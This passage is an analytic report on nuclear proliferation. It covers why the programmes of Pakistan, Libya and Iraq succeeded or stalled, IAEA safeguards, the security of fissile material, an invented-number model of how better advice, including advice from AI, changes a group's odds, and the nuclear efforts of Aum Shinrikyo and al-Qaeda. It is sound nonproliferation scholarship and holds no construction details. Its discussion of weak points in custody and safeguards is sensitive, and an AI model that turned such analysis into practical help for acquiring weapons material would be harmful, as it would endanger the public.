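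Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, thinks the centrifuge plans Khan took from Urenco slowed Pakistan down. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, he writes that the plans were incomplete and inaccurate, left out the designers' reasons for their choices, and described a design Urenco had already abandoned. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler centrifuge to follow them, and then had to change the rest of its enrichment programme to suit. Montgomery cites an estimate by the physicist Scott Kemp that Pakistan's design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two for countries that developed simpler centrifuges by themselves.

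This comparison assumes that Pakistan would have done as well as the average country if it had kept to its own design, but it might not have. Its industry was weak whichever machine it chose, and the countries in Kemp's average may have had better engineers or workshops. Montgomery makes a good case that the stolen plans caused serious problems of their own, but the four-year gap is not a reliable measure of them.

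Pakistan may also have received a weapon design and some fissile material from China in 1982. Dennis, who relied on press reports and had no access to secret information, thinks the gift hardly changed the pace of the programme. Pakistani engineers still had to learn how to build what the Chinese drawings showed. If the reports are right, the case is a strong example of how little a design helps by itself, but it is hard to interpret because Pakistan wanted a supply of weapons that did not depend on China. It would therefore have carried on building its own plants even if its engineers had understood the drawings perfectly.

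Pakistan's programme was not well run. Montgomery describes damaging competition between the uranium and plutonium teams, and almost no supervision of A. Q. Khan. Pakistan still got its weapons, and Mansoor Ahmed's *Pakistan's Pathway to the Bomb* (2022) explains how, drawing on interviews and the private papers of Munir Ahmed Khan, who led the rival organisation. In an endorsement on UTP Distribution's page for the book, the proliferation analyst Joshua Pollack writes that Ahmed shows the programme succeeding despite intrigue and intense personal rivalries.

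### Libya

Libya was the Khan network's biggest customer. Muammar Qadhafi's government began in 1970 by asking China to sell it a finished bomb. When that failed, it tried to buy the means of making one. NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview* records that in 1973 the French government stopped a French company from selling Libya enrichment equipment. The Soviet Union did supply a research reactor, which SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes as the centre of a modest civilian programme.

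The fullest account of Libya's effort is Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's case study in *To Join or Not to Join the Nuclear Club* (Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich, 2013). In the 1980s Libya hired a European expert to develop a centrifuge, but he left around 1991, reportedly without getting one to work. Khan had offered his technology in 1984, but the Libyans turned him down because they did not think they could use it yet. They agreed on a deal in 1991, but sanctions that the United Nations imposed the next year over the bombing of an American airliner prevented delivery. In 1997 Libya ordered a complete enrichment plant from Khan's network, and in 2001 or 2002 it received drawings and manuals for a weapon.

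After Libya renounced the programme in late 2003, international inspectors judged that the plant was still three or four years from starting up, and Libya would have had to find people to run it in that time. The inspectors also confirmed that Libya had not begun any weaponisation work. It had held the drawings for a year or more without using them.

The programme was short of people from the beginning. Egyptian experts who worked at the main research centre in the 1970s recalled that the regime was reluctant even to send students abroad. Those who did go came back very capable and understood what a weapons project would involve, but there were far too few of them to carry one out.

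*Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) reports that staff in Libya's programme left some expensive equipment in its packaging because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would ruin it. Other equipment broke and nobody could mend it, the telephones and photocopiers did not work, and sand clogged the pipes of the Soviet reactor. Many scientists did not come to work. Braut-Hegghammer's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (Good Authority, 2016) explains that some disliked the commute and others had taken second jobs because their salaries were so small. During a conflict between Libya and Egypt in 1977, the Egyptian staff went on strike and apparently won better conditions.

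Libya received some teaching along with hardware and documents, so it is not a pure case of a state that had the materials but no tacit knowledge. *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer of Nuclear and Nuclear-Related Technology* describes how a Swiss family linked to the Khan network gave the Libyans technical training as well as data. The training covered at least part of the work, but Libya had too few people to learn from it.

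### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had more scientists than Libya and got further. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in June 1981, which made Saddam Hussein more determined to have a bomb. He largely left his scientists alone for the next six years, and they achieved little. They had chosen to enrich uranium by a method from the Manhattan Project, which surprised foreign intelligence agencies. Dennis thinks the agencies had misjudged the Iraqis' skill, expecting them to start where other states had left off rather than repeat work from the 1940s.

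In 1985 the leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990, without specifying what it would be. Two years later they could see that they would miss the deadline. Braut-Hegghammer describes shouting, long meetings in which the scientists blamed one another, and an internal reorganisation, but nobody told Saddam. When they could no longer hide the delay, they blamed an agency run by Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil. Saddam responded by putting Kamil in charge of the weapons programme. Kamil threatened to imprison anyone who caused delays on purpose, although he never did. He also ignored Saddam's rule against seeking help abroad and bought equipment in Germany and elsewhere.

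The programme had begun to make progress when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Saddam ordered a crash effort, and that autumn Kamil told him, falsely, that they were close to having a bomb. Defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

Historians disagree about how close Iraq came to building a nuclear weapon. Braut-Hegghammer believes Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if it had stayed out of Kuwait. Dennis accepts that it might eventually have built a bomb, but says it could never have built many by the method it was using. Hymans thinks Saddam never came close. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, Iraq's programme was like Pakistan's, slow and full of quarrels but on its way to success, and it appears as a failure in the table above only because of a war.

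### Four explanations of Libya's failure

Dennis would attribute Libya's slow progress to a lack of skill. He doubts that anyone there could have used the system Khan was selling, and thinks Libya would have kept depending on its supplier for every skill it needed. He compares the purchase to the advanced Western weapons that Qadhafi bought and his armed forces could not operate. This fits his view of missing tacit knowledge as a "show slower", which delays but does not stop a determined state with money and a civilian nuclear industry. Libya had money and plenty of time, but it had hardly any industry and never settled on making the bomb its priority.

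On Dennis's account, better advice would shorten trial and error. A determined state would probably succeed anyway, but it would do so sooner, which would leave other governments less time to respond.

This view is hard to test because almost any history fits it. A late success counts as evidence that tacit knowledge slows programmes down, and a failure can be blamed on a lack of money or will. Dennis does not say how long a delay to expect, and in most of his cases he infers the missing skill from the delay. The Soviet engineers may have spent their four years reinventing American practice, or they may have spent most of that time building facilities.

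Hymans attributes the slow progress mainly to management. He argues that scientists work well on a weapon when the state gives them ample resources, lets them control their own work, and wins their emotional commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. Whether leaders do this depends largely on the state's institutions. In what he calls "Weberian legal-rational" states, officials follow impersonal rules, which makes it harder for a leader to interfere. In "neo-patrimonial" states, power depends on personal loyalty to the ruler, and little prevents him from interfering. Qadhafi's Libya was an extreme neo-patrimonial state, so on this theory its scientists lacked both the independence and the motivation to use anything Libya bought.

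He also claims that outside help greatly benefits well-run projects but does much less for badly run ones and may even harm them. In Yugoslavia, for instance, foreign aid for peaceful nuclear research gave the best scientists contacts in Western Europe. Many of them left, so the people who might have built a bomb were gone when President Tito ordered one in 1974.

If Hymans is right, better advice would widen the gap between states, because well-run programmes would speed up while badly run ones would waste much of it. Michael Chase, reviewing the book, drew the related conclusion that the states most likely to succeed quickly are developed ones with working institutions, including American allies such as Japan and South Korea. People who study proliferation usually worry about other states.

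McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013) debated the theory with Hymans in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*. The Soviet Union was the hardest case for it. Matthew Fuhrmann pointed out that Stalin's state was neo-patrimonial yet ran the second-fastest nuclear weapons project in history. Mao's China was neo-patrimonial too. Hymans replied that institutions create tendencies but "are not destiny". In China, a gifted manager, General Nie Rongzhen, protected the scientists from political interference, and a faction that favoured orderly administration was sometimes stronger than Mao's.

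Hymans's explanation of China is plausible, and he said he chose the case because it was a puzzle for his theory. But the explanation makes the theory harder to test. If a good manager or a helpful faction can make a neo-patrimonial programme succeed, then the type of state predicts less than it seemed to, and the quality of management is easiest to recognise once the outcome is known. Pakistan poses the same problem. A 2013 book review from the Carnegie Endowment accepted that the histories show good management matters but described Hymans's thesis as "far more ambitious", which I think is fair.

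*Ringing in Proliferation* (Montgomery 2005) argued that Iran, Libya and North Korea lacked tacit knowledge and had not been able to cut their development times significantly, despite their dealings with Pakistan. In a later essay, Montgomery blames part of Libya's failure on the help itself, because foreign technology is built on assumptions about the factories, materials and engineers that the user will have. Libya had none of these, and it received a difficult design, incomplete plans and some used or broken parts. Khan said that the Libyans and Iranians lacked the infrastructure, trained people and know-how. Buying from his network also exposed Libya to detection. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping to Libya, and in 2003 they intercepted a ship carrying parts for the Libyan plant.

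Montgomery considers the spread of Khan's centrifuges a success for nonproliferation on balance. Braut-Hegghammer draws almost the opposite lesson from Libya, because a country with very few technical resources of its own assembled much of what it needed while largely escaping international attention. Libya's program can be cited for either view, since its plant never ran but might have by 2007 if Qadhafi had kept going and found the staff.

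Montgomery's history is less reassuring about what states could do with good advice than with bad. Khan's customers suffered because his plans were poor and did not suit them. An adviser who noticed the errors, or who recommended something within the customer's abilities, would have removed part of the problem Montgomery describes. The customers would still have depended on foreign suppliers and risked discovery.

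Braut-Hegghammer agrees with Hymans that dictators ruin their own programmes, but she blames weak states rather than micromanagement. In her account, both Saddam and Qadhafi had weakened the state to protect their own power. Saddam split it into competing agencies, and Qadhafi dismantled most of its institutions in the 1970s in pursuit of a "stateless state". They therefore lacked the administrative means to plan, carry out and monitor a complicated project, let alone micromanage its scientists. Libya could not even get its staff to the laboratory. Its leaders also had little idea how badly the programme was going. They believed they were only five years from a bomb, according to the Vienna research centre VCDNP's summary of a 2017 seminar by Braut-Hegghammer.

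Even good technical advice would not have provided money for salaries or a steady electricity supply. It might have helped leaders check their scientists' work. Gaurav Kampani, another reviewer in the debate over Hymans's book, argued that political leaders lack the expertise to judge their own scientists, and that secrecy makes this worse by keeping the programme from its usual reviewers. Saddam knew his scientists were not telling him everything, and a knowledgeable outsider might have told him what they were hiding. He would still have had to show the outsider the real results, and then find better scientists or a better plan.

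### How much five cases can prove

These explanations overlap, and Libya fits all of them. It lacked skilled people, had an erratic ruler and weak institutions, bought unsuitable equipment, and faced tighter export controls in the 1980s and United Nations sanctions in 1992. Any one of these problems might have been enough to make the programme fail. Removing a single obstacle, such as poor technical information, may therefore change nothing in a programme with this many problems, but the history can't confirm this because nobody removed that obstacle.

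Seventeen projects are also too few to separate the causes statistically, and Hymans concedes that his numerical index of the quality of government is "really very crude". He cites tests by Montgomery that support his view of foreign assistance, but Fuhrmann has argued in a book that peaceful nuclear assistance makes proliferation more likely. Fuhrmann also thinks Libya, Iraq and others would have had a better chance if such assistance had trained more of their people.

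Comparing states that had help with states that did not is also difficult because, as Montgomery notes, those who seek assistance are often the least able to use it. Strong states can do the work themselves, so weak states will be over-represented among those seeking help, and they would have been slow even without it. A simple correlation between help and delay would then reflect who asks for help more than what the help does.

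Two narrower comparisons avoid some of these problems. Kampani asks why Iraq succeeded with ballistic missiles and with chemical and biological weapons while its nuclear programme failed. The ruler and the state were the same in each case, so bad government cannot be the whole explanation, and the difficulty of the nuclear task must have contributed. The other comparison is between customers of the Khan network, which sold related technology to several states. North Korea chose better than Libya and Iran did, and moved quickly to making the parts at home. That suggests the recipient's abilities mattered more than the information. But Montgomery adds that the network did not speed up North Korea's first test, which relied on a different source of fissile material.

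The Non-Proliferation Treaty and tighter export controls could also explain the timing of the slowdown. The treaty, under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970, the year Hymans uses to divide his projects, and governments tightened export controls in the following decades. Hymans considers the treaty an insufficient explanation. Fuhrmann thinks Hymans dismissed several rival explanations too early, including how badly each leader wanted the bomb. The Manhattan Project took place during a world war, whereas Libya's leaders treated their programme partly as something to bargain with.

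The evidence about these programmes is uneven. The Iraqi and Libyan programmes are unusually well known because inspectors went in after they collapsed, but official assessments of them still varied widely. American officials said in 2003 that Libya was "much further advanced" than they had expected, and about two years later a US commission called it "an inept bungler". States that succeeded keep their records closed. Noor (2023), in *Book Review*, criticises earlier histories of Pakistan's programme for neglecting the organisations involved and the competing motives of the people in them, and Georgetown University Press, on its page for *Pakistan's Pathway to the Bomb*, describes a story "obscured by mythmaking".

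The uneven public record probably makes outside information look less useful than it was. Inspectors and journalists have exposed the broken equipment and empty laboratories of failed programs in detail, while a government that used good advice well has strong reasons to keep quiet about it and credit its own scientists.

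## Which barriers are material and which are informational?

Libya lacked so many things at once that we cannot tell from its history which shortage mattered most. Sorting the obstacles by kind helps because an organisation might overcome a lack of engineers by learning, but not a lack of uranium.

*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), which draws on a year of surveys and interviews with weapons experts, says that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons have traditionally relied on materials and equipment, specialised facilities, and human expertise. For nuclear weapons, this section divides expertise into written information and practical skill, and adds organisation and money, which held back both Libya and Iraq. In the table below, "advice" means any words, drawings or software that a group receives from a person or a machine.

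| Barrier | Who controls it | How visible it is to outsiders | Can advice alone remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Governments and the operators they license | High for declared stocks that inspectors can visit, otherwise lower | No |
| Industrial plant | Governments, a few specialised firms and export-control authorities | High for declared plants, lower for secret ones | No, though it may help a state that is building one |
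| Organisation and money | The government or group itself, and whoever funds or sanctions it | Mixed, and even its own leaders may misjudge it | Rarely |
| Practical skill | The people who have it and their employers | Low | Partly, depending on how much of it anyone can put into words |
| Published or secret information | Nobody once it is public, governments while it is secret | Very low | Yes if it is public; if secret, only if the adviser knows it or can work it out |

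Fissile material and industrial plant are material barriers. Skill and organisation fall between material and informational barriers, because people can learn them, but usually by doing the work, which takes colleagues, equipment and money.

Far fewer states have the material and the plants than have the knowledge. Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, a chapter for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, gives figures from around 2016. About 110 states could make at least some of the non-nuclear components used in nuclear facilities. Seventy-one states and Taiwan had significant nuclear activities, but only 15 states operated plants that enrich uranium or reprocess used reactor fuel to separate plutonium. Governments or state-owned companies run many of the world's nuclear facilities, and private operators need a licence.

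### Why control centres on fissile material

Fissile material has no substitute, so a government that keeps it from a newcomer need not worry much about what the newcomer has read. Secrecy is a weaker control because one leak can defeat it, and nobody can recall a paper once libraries have it.

Producing the material is also easier to detect than the later stages of a programme. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain that enrichment and reprocessing tend to need large installations or give off detectable emissions, while weaponisation is hard to observe. Governments have therefore treated material production as both the main constraint on a weapons programme and the best warning of one.

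Inspectors can also count nuclear material. Outside a reactor, the total amount of each kind of uranium or plutonium stays the same, so whatever enters a plant must either still be there or have left in a product or in waste. Knowledge can't be tracked this way, because a scientist who teaches a student still has as much of it afterwards.

Plants that make reactor fuel can also make material for weapons. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid its members to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, provided they accept international monitoring. The United States has tried for decades to go further than the treaty by keeping enrichment and reprocessing technology even from close allies. In 2004 President George W. Bush asked the main supplier countries to stop selling it to any state that did not already have it.

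Acton describes three policies that advanced nuclear states have followed, and the United States has tried all of them. From 1946 to 1954, it developed nuclear technology and refused to share any of it. Since the 1950s, it has sold power reactors on condition that buyers accept monitoring. For most of the time since 1976, it has refrained from reprocessing and urged others to do the same.

Control over plants works only if governments pay attention to it, and they sometimes don't. In 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a new kind of enrichment plant that was to use lasers. Acton reports that the commission didn't consider the risk of the technology spreading to be its responsibility, except for protecting classified information, and that the rest of the executive branch ignored the risk. Among those with detailed knowledge of the process, only the company applying for the licence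 assessed the risk. Its assessment was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

### How IAEA safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep their promises not to use civilian nuclear programmes for weapons. It describes its safeguards as a way to build confidence, give early warning, and prompt others to act.

The IAEA's *Safeguards legal framework* lists three types of safeguards agreement. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that don't have nuclear weapons accept comprehensive safeguards, which cover all their nuclear material. The treaty's recognised nuclear powers volunteer some of their facilities for safeguards. States outside the treaty may accept safeguards on particular items, and India, Israel and Pakistan have done so for facilities they acquired through trade.

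Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the state reports what nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors compare the reports with what they find. Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. Because measurements are never exact and inspectors can check only a sample, they can be statistically confident, but not certain, that nothing is missing. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals.

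None of this physically stops a government from taking its own material. Acton repeats a common comparison of safeguards to burglar alarms rather than door locks. An alarm deters a burglar who expects someone to respond, and safeguards likewise depend on what other states will do about a violation. In 1946 an official American study, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, rejected inspection as a basis for security against atomic war. Acton thinks the report considered only whether inspection could prevent cheating and overlooked whether the fear of exposure might deter it. The record since then is mixed. Inspectors produced enough evidence for formal findings against North Korea in 1994 and Iran in 2005, before either had a weapon, but North Korea still tested one in 2006.

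The system was originally much better at watching declared sites than at finding secret ones. Acton presumes that its designers thought nobody could hide the production of fissile material because it was such a large undertaking. Inspectors learned in Iraq in 1991 that it could be hidden. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that requires a state to declare more and lets inspectors visit more places, some at short notice.

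With a protocol in force, the agency can try to establish that all of a state's material, declared or not, is in peaceful use. It has reached this broader conclusion for 75 states and is still working towards it for another 63, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Governments still bargain over how much inspectors may see. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* describes a proposed agreement that would allow inspections with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites.

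Iran shows the limits of safeguards when a state stops cooperating. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities in June 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported in November 2026 that Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites or enter an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it had declared the year before. According to the European Union's statement, the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities. Safeguards have alerted every government that Iran is keeping inspectors out, but they don't show where the material is.

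### Is a state's material barrier really a knowledge barrier?

A government without fissile material can try to make some, but it needs engineers who can build a plant and keep it running. Its lack of material is therefore partly a lack of skill. If the necessary skill has become common, the material barrier has weakened for every state, even though nobody has relaxed any controls.

The best-known argument that this has already happened is *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014). Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer who once advised the US State Department, traced the history of the gas centrifuge in twenty countries. He concluded that nearly all states could build the basic 1960s machine without foreign help or any material that export controls could stop. He also cited studies kept secret by the American and British governments that he says support this view.

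Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that technology used to be a barrier but slowly stopped being one in the 1970s and 1980s. The tools a programme needed were the most advanced available in the 1950s, but ordinary industry later surpassed them. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA who broadly agrees with Kemp, counts thirteen of the twenty countries Kemp studied as having built enrichment facilities without outside help.

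Kemp argues that politics, rather than technology, explains why so few of the many states able to make the material have weapons. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges independently but never built a bomb. He says most other capable countries have also stopped short, because they value their trade and alliances more than a weapon they don't urgently need, and because they have come to see giving up nuclear weapons as part of behaving responsibly. Volpe (2015), in *Proliferation Persuasion*, similarly describes how, over five decades, most states that acquired the means to produce fissile material put off the weapons option or gave it up.

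Kemp therefore wants governments to address the reasons states want a bomb, such as fear of attack or a wish for status. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), his complaint is that policymakers rely too heavily on restricting what countries can buy.

One reply is that controls can be worth having even if they only delay a state. Kemp largely accepts this. According to Jenkins, he grants that controls make the work harder by forcing a state to develop the machines and spend time finding faults on its own, and he does not propose to abolish them. Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state, makes the same point more forcefully in New Paradigms Forum's *Remarks at the American Academy for Strategic Education*. He says nobody blames doctors for prolonging lives just because they cannot cure mortality. A delay is most useful if governments use it, and Kemp worries that they treat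 the controls as a substitute for diplomacy.

Acton is less convinced that the barrier has gone. He agrees that a growing number of states will probably be able to develop the technology on their own, but he considers the financial and technical obstacles still relatively high. He estimates that enriching uranium on a meaningful scale costs a few hundred million dollars or more. Many governments could afford that, so the cost alone does little to weaken Kemp's argument, but it is a much bigger obstacle for almost any other organisation.

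Kemp himself makes an exception for states that do not know how to run a research and development programme, and he thinks Libya, and possibly Iraq, were among them. He expects this to hold back only a small subset of future proliferators. But if Hymans is right that rulers who interfere with their scientists ruin their own programmes, that subset may include several of the governments that others worry about most. Italy and Sweden had strong engineering industries, so their success is weak evidence of how a country like Libya would do with the same machine.

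Montgomery appears to contradict Kemp in his account of the Khan network, where he argues that the centrifuge slowed its recipients down. He says a technology has to pass through four stages before it changes anything: a new user gains access to it, puts it to work, and fits it into an existing programme, and then other governments react. Lack of skill can stop the process at the second stage, and bad management can stop it at the third. He notes that states passed on sensitive nuclear technology at least fourteen times between 1958 and 2002, with limited success.

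The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. Montgomery mostly writes about states that took over someone else's design, while Kemp's strongest evidence comes from states that developed their own. A country that trains its own engineers may well be able to build centrifuges, even if one that tries to buy the technology instead gets poor results. Montgomery also agrees that motives matter. He lists Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany among the states that never got beyond exploring the idea of nuclear weapons, apparently because they had no clear reason to continue.

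Jenkins thinks the Non-Proliferation Treaty explains much of the restraint that Kemp leaves unexplained. By his count, only nine states are known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining, and all but Iraq and Syria gave it up, voluntarily or after persuasion, well short of a weapon. The count makes the treaty look more effective than it has been, because it omits North Korea, which was a member when inspectors found it in violation and later built a bomb.

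A state that chooses not to build a nuclear weapon looks, from outside, much like one that cannot. We can tell the two explanations apart only by looking at governments that clearly wanted a weapon and failed to build one, and there have been few of them. Kemp has good evidence that many industrial countries could make fissile material if they chose. His claim that nearly all states could do so rests more on the centrifuge's technical simplicity, and the Libyan case suggests that simplicity is not always enough.

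If Kemp is right, better advice from AI would change little for most states, because they have been able to build nuclear weapons for decades and have chosen not to. If his critics are right, a lack of skill still holds back some determined governments, and AI advice would help them more.

### Custody and the non-state group

Experts disagree about whether a non-state group could build a weapon if it had the material, but Acton says most would agree that such a group could not make the material itself. It would have to get the material from a stock that a government owns or oversees, so the main barrier is how well the owners secure that stock. That security depends on guards, budgets and honest record-keeping at the owners' facilities, none of which a group can change by learning more physics.

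Nuclear security means keeping fissile material out of unauthorised hands. Its most important part is physical protection, which denies outsiders access to materials and sites. Good practice adds further layers in case physical protection fails. Regular accounting should reveal a theft, and other measures help the authorities recover what is missing. Laboratories can often help trace recovered material to its source, which gives owners a reason to be careful, since a lapse could embarrass them. The threat of punishment deters terrorists less than it deters states, because some terrorists expect to die, but it may deter the people who finance them.

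The rules on guarding nuclear material are much looser than the rules on declaring it. Acton calls the international arrangements a patchwork, mostly without legal force and with many omissions, and national requirements vary much more than they do for safeguards. He thinks this is partly because, during the Cold War, the superpowers worried far more about new nuclear states than about terrorists, and neither would have welcomed foreign oversight of its own sites. The IAEA also keeps security and safeguards separate, so an inspector who notices poor security during a safeguards visit is not allowed to report it officially.

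### A worked example with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers, which are not estimates of the real risk, shows how the barriers combine. Suppose that a non-state group needs material, skill and organisation, and that its chances of having them are 0.001, 0.1 and 0.1, each independent of the others. Its chance of having all three is 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. If an excellent adviser raises its chance of having the skill to 0.9, its chance of having all three becomes 0.00009, which is nine times larger but still only about 1 in 11,000.

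The ratio measures what the adviser contributed. Because the factors multiply, it is nine whatever the chance of getting material, so we can calculate it without knowing how well governments guard their stocks. Judging how worried to be requires the absolute probability of success and the size of the harm, since nine times a negligible risk may still be negligible. If a success would kill 100,000 people, which is another invented number, the expected deaths from one attempt rise from one to nine.

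The absolute increase in risk also depends heavily on how well the material is secured. If the chance of getting material were 0.1, the same adviser would raise the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 9 in 1,000. The ratio is the same as before, but the increase is a hundred times larger.

| Invented case | Material | Skill | Organisation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
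| Better skill | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.1 | About 1 in 11,000 |
| Worse custody | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Linked factors | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Linked factors, better skill | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 | About 1 in 1,400 |

The factors are probably not independent. A group that can get fissile material is likely to be unusually well organised, and may also have recruited able people. The correct calculation multiplies the chance of material by the chance of skill *given* material, and then by the chance of organisation given both. The two "linked" rows therefore use higher figures, which make the starting risk forty times larger than in the independent case. The adviser multiplies this risk by 1.8 rather than 9, because a group that gets this far often has the skill already, but it adds four times as much absolute risk. Treating the factors as independent can therefore make a risk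 look far too small, and the error tends to grow with each added condition.

Whether or not the factors are linked, the chance of success cannot exceed the chance of getting material, which is 1 in 1,000 in four of the five rows. Advice, however good, can raise that limit only by making material easier to get. It can do this for a state that is learning to produce its own material, so the example suits non-state groups much better than states.

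More attempts also raise the risk. If each of *n* groups has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a hundred groups, that is about 1 in 1,000 at the starting point and about 1 in 110 with better skill. More groups may try if the task begins to look easier. Going from ten groups without the adviser to a hundred with it would multiply the risk by about ninety. But Bajema and Zarka argue that greater capability does not automatically lead anyone to seek a weapon, and that governments can influence intent separately.

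The groups would not be independent either, since they would all be seeking material from the same few stocks. In the extreme case, 0.001 is the chance that any material escapes custody at all, and every group could reach whatever escaped. With a hundred groups, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one has both skill and organisation. Better skill would then raise the overall risk only from about 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 1,000, whereas halving the chance of an escape would halve the risk, however skilled the groups were.

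## Where have non-state groups failed?

Very few non-state groups have tried to acquire nuclear weapons, so there is little evidence about which barrier stops them. The two that tried hardest, of those on record, were Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, and al-Qaeda, the Islamist organisation that carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001. The fullest comparison of the two is *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor* (2005), which RAND, an American research institute, prepared for the US Air Force. Both groups had money, educated members and somewhere to work more or less undisturbed. There is no public evidence that either ever had fissile material.

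### Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara, Aum's leader, at first sought power peacefully but turned to violence after the cult did badly in Japan's 1990 general election. He preached that a nuclear war between the United States and Japan would bring on Armageddon and that only his followers would survive. According to RAND, he was obsessed with nuclear weapons and repeatedly showed his followers a television film about a nuclear war.

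The cult could afford to act on this. Stratfor, a private intelligence firm, estimates that the cult spent tens of millions of dollars on all kinds of weapons of mass destruction. It recruited more than 300 scientists by promising unlimited funds and freedom to do original research. Many had degrees from some of Japan's best universities, but RAND calls many of them "second-rate". Their fields were mostly medicine and biology, and none was clearly a nuclear physicist.

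Aum began by trying to buy a finished weapon in Russia. The Soviet Union had just collapsed, and many Western analysts thought its nuclear sites were badly guarded. Asahara led a delegation to Russia in 1992 and met the vice-president and the speaker of parliament. The head of Russia's Security Council reportedly received between $500,000 and $1 million from the cult. US congressional investigators found that Aum had also recruited at least two Russian nuclear scientists. Kiyohide Hayakawa, a senior member, made eight trips to Russia in 1994. He wrote "Nuclear warhead. How much?" in a notebook, and his shopping list gave the price of a bomb as $15 million. A US senator who took part in 1995 hearings on the cult said it was unclear whether the notes recorded real negotiations.

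Nobody sold Aum Shinrikyo a nuclear weapon or any fissile material, and Russia's nuclear energy minister would not meet its representatives. RAND suggests that the Russians may have suspected a foreign intelligence service was behind the cult or feared the consequences of a sale, or that Aum's contacts may not have been good enough. The cult also bought a sheep farm in Australia, partly to mine uranium, but found little. Australia then refused to readmit some of the key people.

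By then Asahara was short of time, because he had prophesied that Armageddon would begin in 1995 and his standing depended on something dramatic happening that year. The cult's chemical weapons programme was much further along than its nuclear one, so in March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. The Japanese and Russian authorities then broke up the organisation.

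Lack of material was probably the main obstacle. Asahara's deadline explains why the cult gave up on nuclear weapons when it did, but the cult had no material to build one with anyway. Lack of knowledge had a less direct effect. RAND reports that the leaders realised how hard a weapon would be to build and preferred to spend their money on chemicals, but nobody tested the cult's ability to build one. RAND mentions no fraud by sellers. Japan's strong legal protection for religious organisations kept the police away until after the attack.

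Historians can be confident that Aum's efforts in Russia failed, but they can be much less sure why. RAND calls the information on Aum's activities there incomplete, and the Russians involved had good reason to play down their part. Most officials denied helping the cult at all until Senate investigators found photographs of several of them with Asahara in Aum's publications.

Information was evidently easier to get than material. In 2000, five years after the attack, Japanese police found that members of the surviving organisation had collected confidential data on nuclear facilities in several countries. A spokesman said they wanted to know how to respond to an accident.

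### Al-Qaeda

Osama bin Laden said in January 1999 that acquiring weapons to defend Muslims was a religious duty. The evidence of how much he would spend on a nuclear weapon is inconsistent. According to RAND, al-Qaeda may have had hundreds of millions of dollars in total. Jamal al-Fadl, a former member who testified for the prosecution at an American trial in 2001, said the group had been willing to pay $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in 1993, although he did not know whether the sale went through. The political scientist John Mueller, quoted by Econlib (2011), points to a computer seized in Afghanistan in 2001 that showed a budget of $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction, almost all of it for crude chemical work.

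These figures are compatible, because a group can offer a lot of money for material while spending almost nothing on research. Together they suggest that al-Qaeda hoped to overcome the material barrier by buying what it needed, and had barely started on the other barriers.

Al-Qaeda was bad at buying nuclear material. While the group was based in Sudan, bin Laden's agent for nuclear purchases apparently fell for an offer of low-grade reactor fuel that was useless for a weapon. Al-Qaeda also reportedly paid for "red mercury", a supposed nuclear material that in most cases was either fictitious or radioactive waste. RAND quotes the explanation that "Osama's buyers weren't physicists".

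Al-Qaeda looked for expert advice in Afghanistan, where the Taliban government sheltered it. Harmouch (2026, *Washington Quarterly*) describes its ties with a Pakistani organisation run by retired nuclear scientists and military officers. Bin Laden met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, who had worked in Pakistan's civilian nuclear programme for 38 years. Bin Laden said that an allied group had obtained radioactive material, and Mahmood reportedly told him it could not be used for a nuclear weapon. RAND thinks Mahmood probably lacked the specialised knowledge to build a weapon himself, though he might have helped to recruit others.

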